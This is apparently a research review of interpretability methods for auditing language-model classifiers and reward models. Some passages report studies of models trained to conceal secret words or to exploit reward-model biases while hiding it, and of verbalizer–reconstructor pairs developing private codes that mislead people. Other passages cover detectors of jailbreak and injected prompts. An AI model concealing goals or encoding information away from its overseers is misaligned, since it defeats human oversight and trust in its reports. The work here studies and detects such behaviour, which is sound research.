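| Span | Times it appears |
|---|---|
| "Crazy Glue to fix a chipped fing" | 4 |
| "How do I paint fing" | 3 |
| "Can I save dried out" | 3 |

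Fingernails and nail polish would explain all three fragments better than repairs do. Wu and colleagues don't suggest this reading. It is an inference from the fragments, and three are too few to confirm it.

The mistake makes no difference for toxicity, where GPT-4o-mini rated the feature "No". But it would matter to a shop that wants a classifier to pick out questions about cosmetics. The summary about repairing items would again get a "No", so the penalty would discourage the use of one of the most relevant features. If the shop wanted to pick out questions about home repairs instead, the same summary would get a "Yes", and the penalty would not apply to a feature that responds to nail polish.

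The checking step wouldn't catch this, because the summary fits the ten spans. The rating step wouldn't either, because it starts from the summary, as it did with the mayonnaise feature. In the cosmetics case, the classifier's accuracy might fall, but nothing would show that this feature was the cause.

The theft feature has a similar problem, although its rating looked easy. Five of its ten spans are "I'm planning a trip to an am" or "How do I get into an am", which mention no theft and may continue with "amusement park". Others end in "rob a" or "steal diamonds from a". The feature could respond to a place that the text is about to name, whether or not anyone plans to rob it. If GPT-4o-mini was wrong to rate the feature relevant, the classifier can use it without penalty and may flag people planning a trip to an amusement park.

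### Describing a feature without its texts

The cut-off spans are a problem only for methods that rely on spans. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid them with *SAEVerbalizer*, which trains a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone. They developed it partly in response to evidence that descriptions based on activating texts can be too broad or fail to match the feature's meaning. They cite FADE (Puri and colleagues, 2025) for the second fault.

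Their method adds the feature's direction to the model's internal vectors while the model reads a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. For training, they used up to 48,000 features with existing descriptions from Neuronpedia. A language model had filtered these to keep the coherent and specific ones. (Related models, called activation readers, describe the representation of a whole text.)

The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 gave the best results, at layer 16. Its descriptions of features it hadn't seen in training agreed with the existing descriptions 52% of the time, or 56% for features that passed a stricter quality filter. Agreement was lower at deeper layers and much lower for smaller models. At layer 22 of the one-billion-parameter version, it was 4% to 7% for the same two groups of features.

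Agreement with the existing descriptions can't prove whether the new ones are right or wrong, because the existing ones also come from activating texts and may contain mistakes. A model trained on thousands of them could learn their typical errors, so even high agreement could reflect shared mistakes. The model may be most useful in an audit for identifying disagreements. For example, if it described the supposed repair feature as being about fingernails, a person would know to check that feature again.

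Liu and Deng's alternative requires neither texts nor a trained describer. They multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix the language model uses to choose its next token, to find which tokens the feature makes more likely. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, these tokens included "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". They then set such features to zero and measured the change in the model's score for the top token. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of matched size.

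This works only for some features. In the Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features had a coherent list of tokens. The list also shows how the feature affects the language model's next word, which may not matter to a probe that reads the vector directly. The list could still help with the span "fing", where words about nails would support one reading and words about tools the other.

### Testing a description on new texts

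The most direct way to choose between two readings is to write texts that fit only one of them. "How do I glue a broken chair leg?" fits the repairs reading, while "Which nail polish lasts longest?" is about fingernails but not repairs. A developer can run a few sentences of each kind through Mistral and the autoencoder and see which ones activate the feature. Some should include unrelated words that contain the letters "fing", in case the feature responds only to spelling.

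McCann proposes an automated test of whether a description distinguishes a feature from similar ones, but reports no results. For each feature, the test finds the eight neighbours with the most similar activity. For each neighbour, it takes four pairs of texts, in which one text activates only the original feature and the other activates only the neighbour. A judge uses the original feature's description to rate how likely each text is to activate that feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates it gets the higher rating, so a description that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5.

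Each feature would need 64 judgements, or about 3.4 million in total for the 53,351 features active in the toxicity data. Describing and rating these features already takes roughly 160,000 requests.

A developer could reduce the work by testing only the features that matter most to an ordinary probe. For a linear probe, feature $c$ contributes $a_c\,(\theta\cdot w_c)$ to the score, so the developer can rank features by their contributions without running the language model again. Testing 67 of them, the number SHIFT's search found for Pythia, would take about 4,300 judgements. The ranking should leave out features aligned with a dominant direction, because their contributions may largely cancel. The developer should also look for the remaining features in a second autoencoder trained with a different seed before asking people to rely on their descriptions.

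## Models that describe their own activations

A description written from activating texts can be wrong because the texts are few or cut short. An *activation reader* instead takes the vector itself as input. It is a language model trained to describe a representation in words or answer questions about it. Researchers usually build one from a copy of the model that produced the vector because they believe a model can interpret its own representations best. GPT-4o-mini lacked this advantage in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

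### Is a model its own best interpreter?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, call this belief the *privileged access hypothesis*. To test it, they trained several language models to describe the sparse autoencoder features of one target, Llama-3.1-8B. Each model received a feature's direction in place of a word's vector and learned to produce the feature's existing description. For models whose vectors have a different number of dimensions from the target's, they added a matrix to convert the direction.

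A language model then judged how well the new descriptions of 1,550 unseen features agreed with the existing ones. The researchers also tested descriptions of whole representations of ordinary text. These had no existing descriptions to compare against, so a second model used each new description to predict how strongly each token would match the representation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Both scores are out of 100.

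| Source of the description | Agreement on new features | Score on whole representations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion matrix starts random | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion matrix fitted first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copied from the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
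| The target itself, without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Whether a model is related to the target seems to matter more than whether it is the target itself. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, does as well as Llama-3.1-8B. The 70-billion-parameter model does worse despite its size, but its score on whole representations nearly triples when the researchers first fit the matrix that aligns the two models' vectors. Li and colleagues suggest that the similarity between two models' vectors predicts how well one can describe the other.

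Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reply that this advantage comes from the architecture, not from introspection. A model works in its own representational space whenever it processes text, whereas another model first has to learn a translation. Introspection in the strong sense would require an internal state that represents another internal state. Singh and colleagues did not rerun the experiment, but the table supports their argument. The target tied with Llama-3-8B, as a shared space predicts, although it should have done better if it could inspect itself.

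Their reply doesn't cover another experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained models to predict how a hint such as "Hint: A" would affect Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question. Qwen's predictions about itself were entirely correct 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B's predictions about Qwen. Both models read only the question, so mismatched vectors can't explain the gap. Qwen may simply compute the answer it would give, which Llama can only estimate. Discussing an earlier study, Singh and colleagues accept this kind of self-simulation as privileged access but not as introspection.

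Other evidence on whether models predict their own behaviour better than outside models can is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped outside models predict its behaviour more than explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answers. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature no better than they predict other models' temperatures.

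One experiment by Singh and colleagues is close to a classifier audit. They repeated a test in which researchers train a logistic regression on a model's vectors to detect ethical violations in short statements, then sort the statements into two groups by the regression's output. The model sees some statements with their group labels and has to label new ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did well above chance, which the original study took as evidence that the model monitors its activations. But when Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethics labels before training the regression, so that its direction no longer matched any meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the larger group. In the original test, the model had probably worked out what the group labels meant by reading the statements, which doesn't require monitoring its activations.

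Whichever side is right about introspection, an auditor should build the reader from the classifier's own language model or a closely related one.

### Asking questions about a vector

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers that answer questions. Using one takes four steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and save its vectors from one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer's number, one placeholder for each saved vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
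3. Run the oracle on the prompt and, after its second layer, add each saved vector to the oracle's own vector at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

If $h$ is the oracle's vector at a placeholder and $v$ is the saved vector, the third step replaces $h$ with

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

This rescales the saved vector, $v$, to the length of the oracle's own vector, $h$. For example, if $h=(3,4)$, which has length 5, then $v=(0,20)$ and $v=(0,2)$ both contribute $(0,5)$. Vectors from different sources therefore arrive at a comparable size, but the oracle receives only their directions, not their original lengths.

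The training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions that the target model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to reproduce up to 20 tokens from just before or after the ones that supplied the vectors. Training took only 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B.

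The hardest tests used models that conceal information. Earlier researchers had trained 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each to give hints about one secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On a task where Llama-3.3-70B secretly follows an encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. Naming the secret word is better evidence than naming a text's topic, because the word appears nowhere in the model's input.

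An oracle that is right 21% of the time gives wrong answers that read just like its right ones. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a way to tell them apart by comparing five confidence scores on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each score on each of four oracles. A confidence score is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are correct. The oracles were right on 17% to 65% of the samples.

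The oracle's numerical confidence ratings did not usefully indicate whether its answers were correct. One oracle's ratings were higher, on average, when it was wrong. Agreement among repeated answers was a much better indicator. In one pair of examples, the oracle gave a confidence of 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer. When Torrielli and colleagues asked each question 20 times, 75% of the answers agreed in the correct example and 10% in the incorrect one.

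The best method was to list the 20 possible words and compare the probabilities that the oracle gave to each. This raised accuracy, sometimes more than doubling it, because it excluded generic answers such as "secret". An auditor could do the same with a list of suspected shortcuts, such as gender, text length and hospital name. But the method always picks something from the list, so it would give a wrong answer if the true shortcut were not on it.

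### Descriptions that have to rebuild the vector

An oracle can learn only from questions whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a system without this requirement. The system has the same overall design as a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a passage of English instead of a list of feature activations.

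It consists of two models, both built from the target. The *verbalizer* receives a vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor*, which has only the target's layers up to the one under study, reads the description and produces a vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

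Here $h$ is the original vector scaled to length 1, $V$ is the verbalizer, $z$ is a description $V$ writes, and $R$ is the reconstructor.

The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the target model and can't do their jobs at first, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would need to keep track of to continue each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the vectors, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vectors from the summaries. After the warm start, the pair captures 30% to 40% of the variation between vectors.

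In the main stage, the reconstructor still learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer gets a higher reward for descriptions that the reconstructor turns into a closer match to the original activation. A penalty keeps its writing near the style of the warm start, because some runs without a warm start produced garbled text that only the reconstructor could use. The finished systems capture 60% to 80% of the variation, which is similar to the share captured by Wu and colleagues' autoencoders, although the models differ.

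Anthropic, where most of the researchers work, used the system to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote in it, which suggested that the model had misidentified the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

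They also ran a controlled test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such biases. AI agents then tried to find out why the model behaved oddly. With a natural language autoencoder, some succeeded without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. The website Noqta reports a success rate of 12% to 15% with the natural language autoencoder, against less than 3% for the baselines.

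The choice of layer made a large difference. The output of a reader for a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias, while the output of a reader for a layer two-thirds of the way through named particular biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor of a classifier can't choose the layer, because the reader has to match the one the classifier uses.

### Useful descriptions with false details

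The training objective does not require descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of the claims about the input text were false, and that this share stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that reappeared at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Checking for repeated claims is less useful when a classifier reads only the last token, because a true detail found at an earlier token may not be in the vector the classifier receives.

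Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026). They found that the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. By the end of training, the source text contradicted or failed to support 78% to 84% of the claims. With the readers Anthropic had released for four open models, the figure was 76% to 93%.

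The same descriptions were still informative. Given only a description from one of the released readers, a language model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One example suggests how a description can get details wrong and still be informative. The source text ends with a man's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gives it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but the description correctly conveys that the text has just revealed someone's real name, and the last two names sound similar to the correct one.

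The figures for unsupported claims may exaggerate the problem. The judge checks claims against the source text, so it could mark a correct statement about what the model expects next as unsupported. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* similarly avoids calling implausible claims "false" because they might still describe the underlying computation. This can't explain the invented names, though. The difference between a flat rate and a rising one could come from the models or the judges, and the results so far don't show which.

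Lek and colleagues trace part of the trouble to what the reconstruction score can't reward. If the vector $H$ and the reconstructor's guess $u$ both have length 1, then $\lVert H-u\rVert^2=2-2H\cdot u$. Let $\mu(z)$ be the average of all the vectors that fit the description $z$. The best guess points along this average, and its expected error is

$$2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

Suppose there are four equally likely vectors, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Their average is zero, so the error is 2. The correct description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the average of the other two is also zero. The error is still 2, so the verbalizer gains nothing from a true and informative description.

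Their remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the true vector is $(1,0)$ and the noisy copy is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, which is equally close to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The word "horizontal" now lets the reconstructor tell which of the two is correct, so the description is rewarded for including it. On all three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while slowing the growth of unsupported claims and writing faults. The mathematics explains why Flow-NLA can reward more information, but not why false details should become rarer, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording.

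Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested single claims by changing them. If a description mentions a lemon cake, for example, one could change "lemon" to "cherry" and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Let $\tilde r$ be a reconstruction score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and let $z_{\neg c}$ be the description with claim $c$ changed. The claim is *grounded* if

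$$\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

exceeds a small threshold. The released reader for Qwen-2.5-7B had a score of 0.84, but only about 2% of its 1,517 specific claims were grounded. This is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that the vector does contain. Still, the score must come mainly from the gist of the descriptions, so it tells an auditor little about any particular detail.

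Grounded claims can also be false. Dingeto trained small systems on artificial stories in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed what Dingeto calls *private codes*. For example, the verbalizer might write "red" whenever a hat is blue, and the reconstructor might learn to read "red" as blue. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the description would mislead a person. Replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately exposes the code. In Dingeto's runs, this reduced the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Dingeto demonstrated these codes only in the artificial setting, not in the released reader.

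Dingeto proposes to retrain the target model so that a simple probe can always read chosen facts from its vectors. This made descriptions of those facts almost entirely true in the artificial stories, but only 44% to 46% true on a small real language model. Retraining the language model wouldn't help much with an existing classifier because it changes the classifier's input. Also, if a probe can read the chosen facts, an auditor could use the probe instead of the descriptions.

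### Identifying a vector and explaining it

Even a description with no false details about the text might not explain what a vector does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. When such a claim does affect the score, it does so by moving the rebuilt vector closer to or further from the original, whether or not the claim is true.

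The best reply comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, then added the difference to the model's own vector as it ran. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and applied the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't mention giving an odd answer, so the description seems to have captured something the model used to choose its answer.

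Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words identify a state that affects the output, but they argue that the intervention established this and the reconstruction score did not. A false account that led to the same vector would have scored just as high. They are right about the score, but the experiment also shows that natural language autoencoders make such interventions easy to set up, and Šekrst and Geld recommend testing a sample of claims this way.

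The disagreement matters most for what nobody can check directly, such as the claim that a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned testing less often when they made test prompts more realistic, and more often when they steered the model towards thinking of tests. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that merely tracked how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way.

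### Reading a classifier's weights

This objection is less serious for a linear classifier, because its formula already specifies what the weight vector $\theta$ does. An auditor needs a reader only to identify which properties of a text the direction corresponds to. False details are still a serious problem, because a single invented one could lead the auditor to look for a shortcut that doesn't exist.

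A developer could insert $\theta$ into an oracle and ask what $\theta$ represents. The rescaling would do no harm, because the length of $\theta$ affects the classifier's confidence but not its ranking of texts. Li and colleagues tested their readers on autoencoder features, whole representations and differences between representations, but not on a classifier's weights. Karvonen and colleagues designed their oracles for the same three kinds of vector. We therefore can't tell from either group's results how accurately an oracle would describe $\theta$.

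A reader may also misdescribe a classifier's weight vector because it isn't a typical representation. Suppose a message's toxic intent $t$ and length $l$ are independent, each with variance 1, and its representation is $x=(t+l,\;l)$. The weights $\theta=(1,-1)$ give a score of exactly $t$, so the classifier ignores length. But a message whose representation was $(1,-1)$ would have $t=2$ and $l=-1$. A reader that treated $\theta$ as a representation would describe it as "toxic and unusually short", and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses length.

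Multiplying $\theta$ by the covariance matrix of the representations corrects this:

$$\Sigma\,\theta=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the direction in which toxic intent alone moves a representation. In general, $\Sigma\theta$ shows how the representations of high-scoring texts differ from those of low-scoring ones, so it resembles the differences that oracles can already take as input. But it also includes anything that merely correlates with the score. An auditor would benefit from getting descriptions of both vectors and treating each as a source of hypotheses.

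A developer should first try this on classifiers with known shortcuts. They could train some classifiers on biographies in which gender predicts profession, and train others without the shortcut on balanced biographies. They could then ask the oracle to choose between gender, profession, text length and "none of these", and record how often it is right. Testing the oracle on classifiers trained on shuffled labels would show how often it assigns a meaning to a direction that has none.

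Natural language autoencoders offer a more direct test of reliance. A developer could have the verbalizer describe a biography's representation, change only the claim that the subject is a woman, and rebuild a vector from each version. If $z$ is the original description and $z'$ the edited one, the classifier's score changes by

$$\theta\cdot\big(R(z')-R(z)\big)$$

The calculation doesn't require running the rest of the language model, so a developer could repeat it for thousands of texts, multiplying by each representation's original length. A large average change would suggest that the classifier relies on gender. Changing the biography itself would give stronger evidence, because the reconstructor may have learned to associate "woman" with other things, such as nursing. A change near zero would be harder to interpret, since the classifier may get gender from the 20% to 40% of the variation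 that the descriptions don't capture.

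## Audits of real classifiers

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers had planted the shortcut or at least knew what it was, as with gender in the biographies. People who audit a real classifier don't know which shortcuts it has learned, or whether it has learned any.

### A classifier for prompts about bioweapons

Much of the later work responds to *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a short study that Anthropic's interpretability team released in October 2024. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect prompts that seek harmful information about biological weapons. The results are preliminary, and the team asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

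Researchers trained one logistic regression on autoencoder features and another on raw vectors. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test data included several other synthetic datasets and one called "human". For the regression on autoencoder features, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights favoured using few features. The researchers could then look up the most important features and read the prompts that activated them.

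One important feature responded to instructions about academic formatting, which seemed to have nothing to do with the task. Its large negative weight pushed the classifier towards "harmless". The feature was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and a strong majority of its activity was on harmless prompts. The classifier had therefore learned a real pattern in the data, even though formatting instructions don't make a prompt safe.

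Bricken and colleagues then set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on all the datasets except two of the synthetic ones and the "human" one, where the effect was neutral. Performance is expected to fall when the test prompts share the quirk of the training prompts, so a developer who relied on the synthetic scores would have put the shortcut back. But removing it didn't improve performance on the "human" dataset either.

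The feature also swayed the classifier trained on raw vectors, so the readable classifier had helped to find a fault in the unreadable one.

On prompts translated into other languages or converted into encodings such as base64, the feature probe had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw probe. Later tests by Kantamneni and colleagues with stronger raw probes suggest that features contribute little to such gains.

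Taking each feature's maximum activation over the whole prompt worked best on the synthetic data, but using only the last token's activations worked best on the "human" data. Bricken and colleagues suggest that taking the maximum gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, and so more ways to fit quirks of the synthetic text.

The most puzzling result is that a classifier trained only on the residual, the part of each vector that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, did about as well as the others. The researchers didn't investigate why, but they suggest that the autoencoder's sparsity penalty may be responsible. If the penalty shrinks a feature's activation from 5 to 4, the residual contains the feature's direction at strength 1, and a classifier can compensate with a weight five times as large.

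If this is the reason, the residual mostly repeats concepts that the features already cover, and a penalty on the features' directions would also apply to the residual. Wu and colleagues' Top-K autoencoder doesn't have this shrinkage, so training a probe on its residual alone would be an easy way to estimate how much their list of features leaves out.

### Cues that identify a dataset

The researchers noticed the formatting feature because it looked odd when they read it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) instead used a calculation to look for shortcuts. Its classifiers detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards or instructions hidden in an email that an AI agent will read. The roughly 105,000 prompts come from 18 datasets. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a classifier can often get the label right just by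 recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

In ordinary cross-validation, each dataset contributes prompts to both the training and the test data. A raw probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 with this method. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time and trained on the others, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

To find features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin trained a feature probe on all the data and then retrained it without each dataset in turn. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's *retention* is

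$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

For example, if a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the data, 1.9 without one dataset and 0.06 without another, its retention is at most 3%. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is 50% or less. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) were on Gemma-3-27B. The proportion depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it is 14% with a cutoff of 30% and 56% with a cutoff of 70%.

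Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts as in benign ones. Anyone who only compared frequencies would have taken them as good evidence of an attack.

The retention test can mislabel features in both directions. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects it will lose its weight when that dataset is left out, and so count as a shortcut. A shortcut that many datasets share will keep its weight whichever one is left out. The academic-formatting feature was active in three synthetic datasets, so this test might well have failed to flag it as a shortcut.

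Removing the 14 features lowered the classifier's average AUC on the datasets with both kinds of prompt only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features supplied the same information. Using all the features, a separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the flagged shortcuts cause the drop in AUC. Gender in the biographies was easier to deal with, since people could remove most of its influence by switching off a few dozen features.

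Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the raw vectors that best identify the dataset. Overall accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset to a loss of 34.4 on another. Some directions that identify a dataset evidently also help identify an attack, so a developer can't simply delete them.

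### What an analyst sees

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that analysts can use to decide which of thousands of features to read. The three developed it at Capital One and Northeastern University. Their main example is a BERT model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which eight are active on each token.

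The analyst starts from a type of error. Suppose the model often labels technology articles as business. For each feature, SAEfarer takes the articles that activate it and calculates

$$\frac{\text{articles predicted as business that are really technology}}{\text{all articles that activate the feature}}$$

The tool then ranks the features by this share. The analyst can also rank them by overall error rate, or by how often the model predicts a given topic when they are active. The tool also displays how common each feature is, because a feature active on only two articles, both misclassified, would have an error rate of 100%.

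Selecting a feature opens a page with snippets of the articles that activate it most, a table of predicted and true labels for all the articles that activate it, and a chart of how the model's probabilities vary with activation strength. The analyst can type in new text to test a guess about what the feature means.

Some features are easy to understand, such as one for sports statistics and another for Nintendo consoles. Others look clear only at their strongest activations. One feature's top snippets are all about the Space Shuttle, but it also activates more weakly on a snippet about a person being "shuttled" around. The rankings treat all activations above zero alike, so a feature's error rate may come mostly from articles that don't fit its apparent meaning.

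Five PhD students who work on interpretability each explored the news model for 30 minutes. They gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good", and they found the rankings helpful. But some found features with high error rates and couldn't tell whether the model or the label was wrong, because the tool showed only snippets. When they copied a snippet into the test box, the feature sometimes responded differently, because the rest of the article had affected its original response. Some also doubted the quality of the autoencoder.

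The study measured how usable the tool was, not how many faults people found by using it. Kerrigan and colleagues also note that the rankings show correlation, not causation, so an analyst would still have to test whether the model relies on a feature.

### What people reward in chatbot replies

Reward models deserve particular attention because a chatbot trained with one can pick up its shortcuts. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an early report posted on a web forum, looked for the features that most raised or lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead audited the training data, covering seven public collections of human preferences.

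Each item in these collections is a pair of replies with a label showing which one a person preferred. Movva and colleagues converted each reply to a vector, subtracted one vector from the other, and trained a small autoencoder on the differences, with 32 features per collection and about four active on each pair. Each feature therefore represents a way two replies can differ, such as one using emojis. GPT-5 described each feature from five pairs. A smaller model then applied the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discarded descriptions that failed to predict the feature's values.

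They next fitted a logistic regression for each feature $z_j$ with the difference in length $\ell$ as a control:

$$P(\text{first reply preferred})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. From this they calculated how much a feature changes a reply's chance of winning when length stays the same:

| Collection | What the reply does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
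| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Advises directly instead of asking a question | +7% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | Replies with a joke instead of advice | +3% |

The LMArena result points to a safety problem. In the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, the researchers found that one reply correctly refused a toxic request, the other often complied, and people overwhelmingly chose the second. They then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained reward models on the relabeled data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no loss on other tests. This is much stronger evidence than the regression because it shows that changing the labels changed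 the model's behavior. A search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" might have found many of the same pairs, but someone would first have had to suspect that refusals were the problem.

The sustainability result shows that an accurate description can mislead. The examples suggest that raters marked down remarks about sustainability because the prompts were about other things. The figure alone could give the impression that the raters disliked environmentalism, though 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to mark down such remarks even in answers to questions about the environment.

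Wu and colleagues' reward-modelling classifier was trained on part of HH-RLHF, so it may share that dataset's bias against uncertainty. Preferences vary between datasets. For example, flippant jokes make a reply more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) looked for features inside a reward model trained on safety data. They compared each feature's total activation on preferred and rejected replies, then had GPT-4o rate the most distinctive features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety. They kept 32 features that scored 5, used them to score every training pair, and removed the lowest-scoring pairs. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs did better on safety.

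This procedure discards features that separate preferred from rejected replies but are unrelated to safety. An auditor would be most interested in those features, since they may be shortcuts. Shi and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's ratings of 500 random features with people's, and over 80% were identical. But people and GPT-4o rated the features from the same text, so both could make the same mistake, as they might with Wu and colleagues' fingernail feature.

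### Reward models that favour formatting

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) started from a known bias, a preference for replies with Markdown formatting such as bold text and bullet points. They generated 500 pairs of replies with the same words, one formatted and one not. They then chose the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set them to zero while the reward model ran.

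They tested six reward models on a benchmark with three levels. In the easy comparisons, the correct reply has the better formatting. In the normal ones, both replies have the same formatting, and in the hard ones, the incorrect reply has the better formatting. The table gives averages over the six models, calculated from their individual results:

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
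| Formatting features set to zero | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |

The loss on easy comparisons is a good sign, because a model that ignores formatting should lose the benefit of it. For such a model, the two levels should also be equal, but the gap between them shrank only from 42 points to about 30, so the ten features account for less than a third of it. The rest may come from other aspects of style or from information about formatting that these features miss.

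Switching off the same features had very different effects on different models. When Sun and colleagues switched off features in the reward model Tulu that they had found in another reward model, its accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its accuracy on easy ones fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. The correction had gone too far, because Tulu now did better when the *incorrect* reply had the better formatting. An auditor can't assume that features found in one classifier will suit another, even when both come from the same language model.

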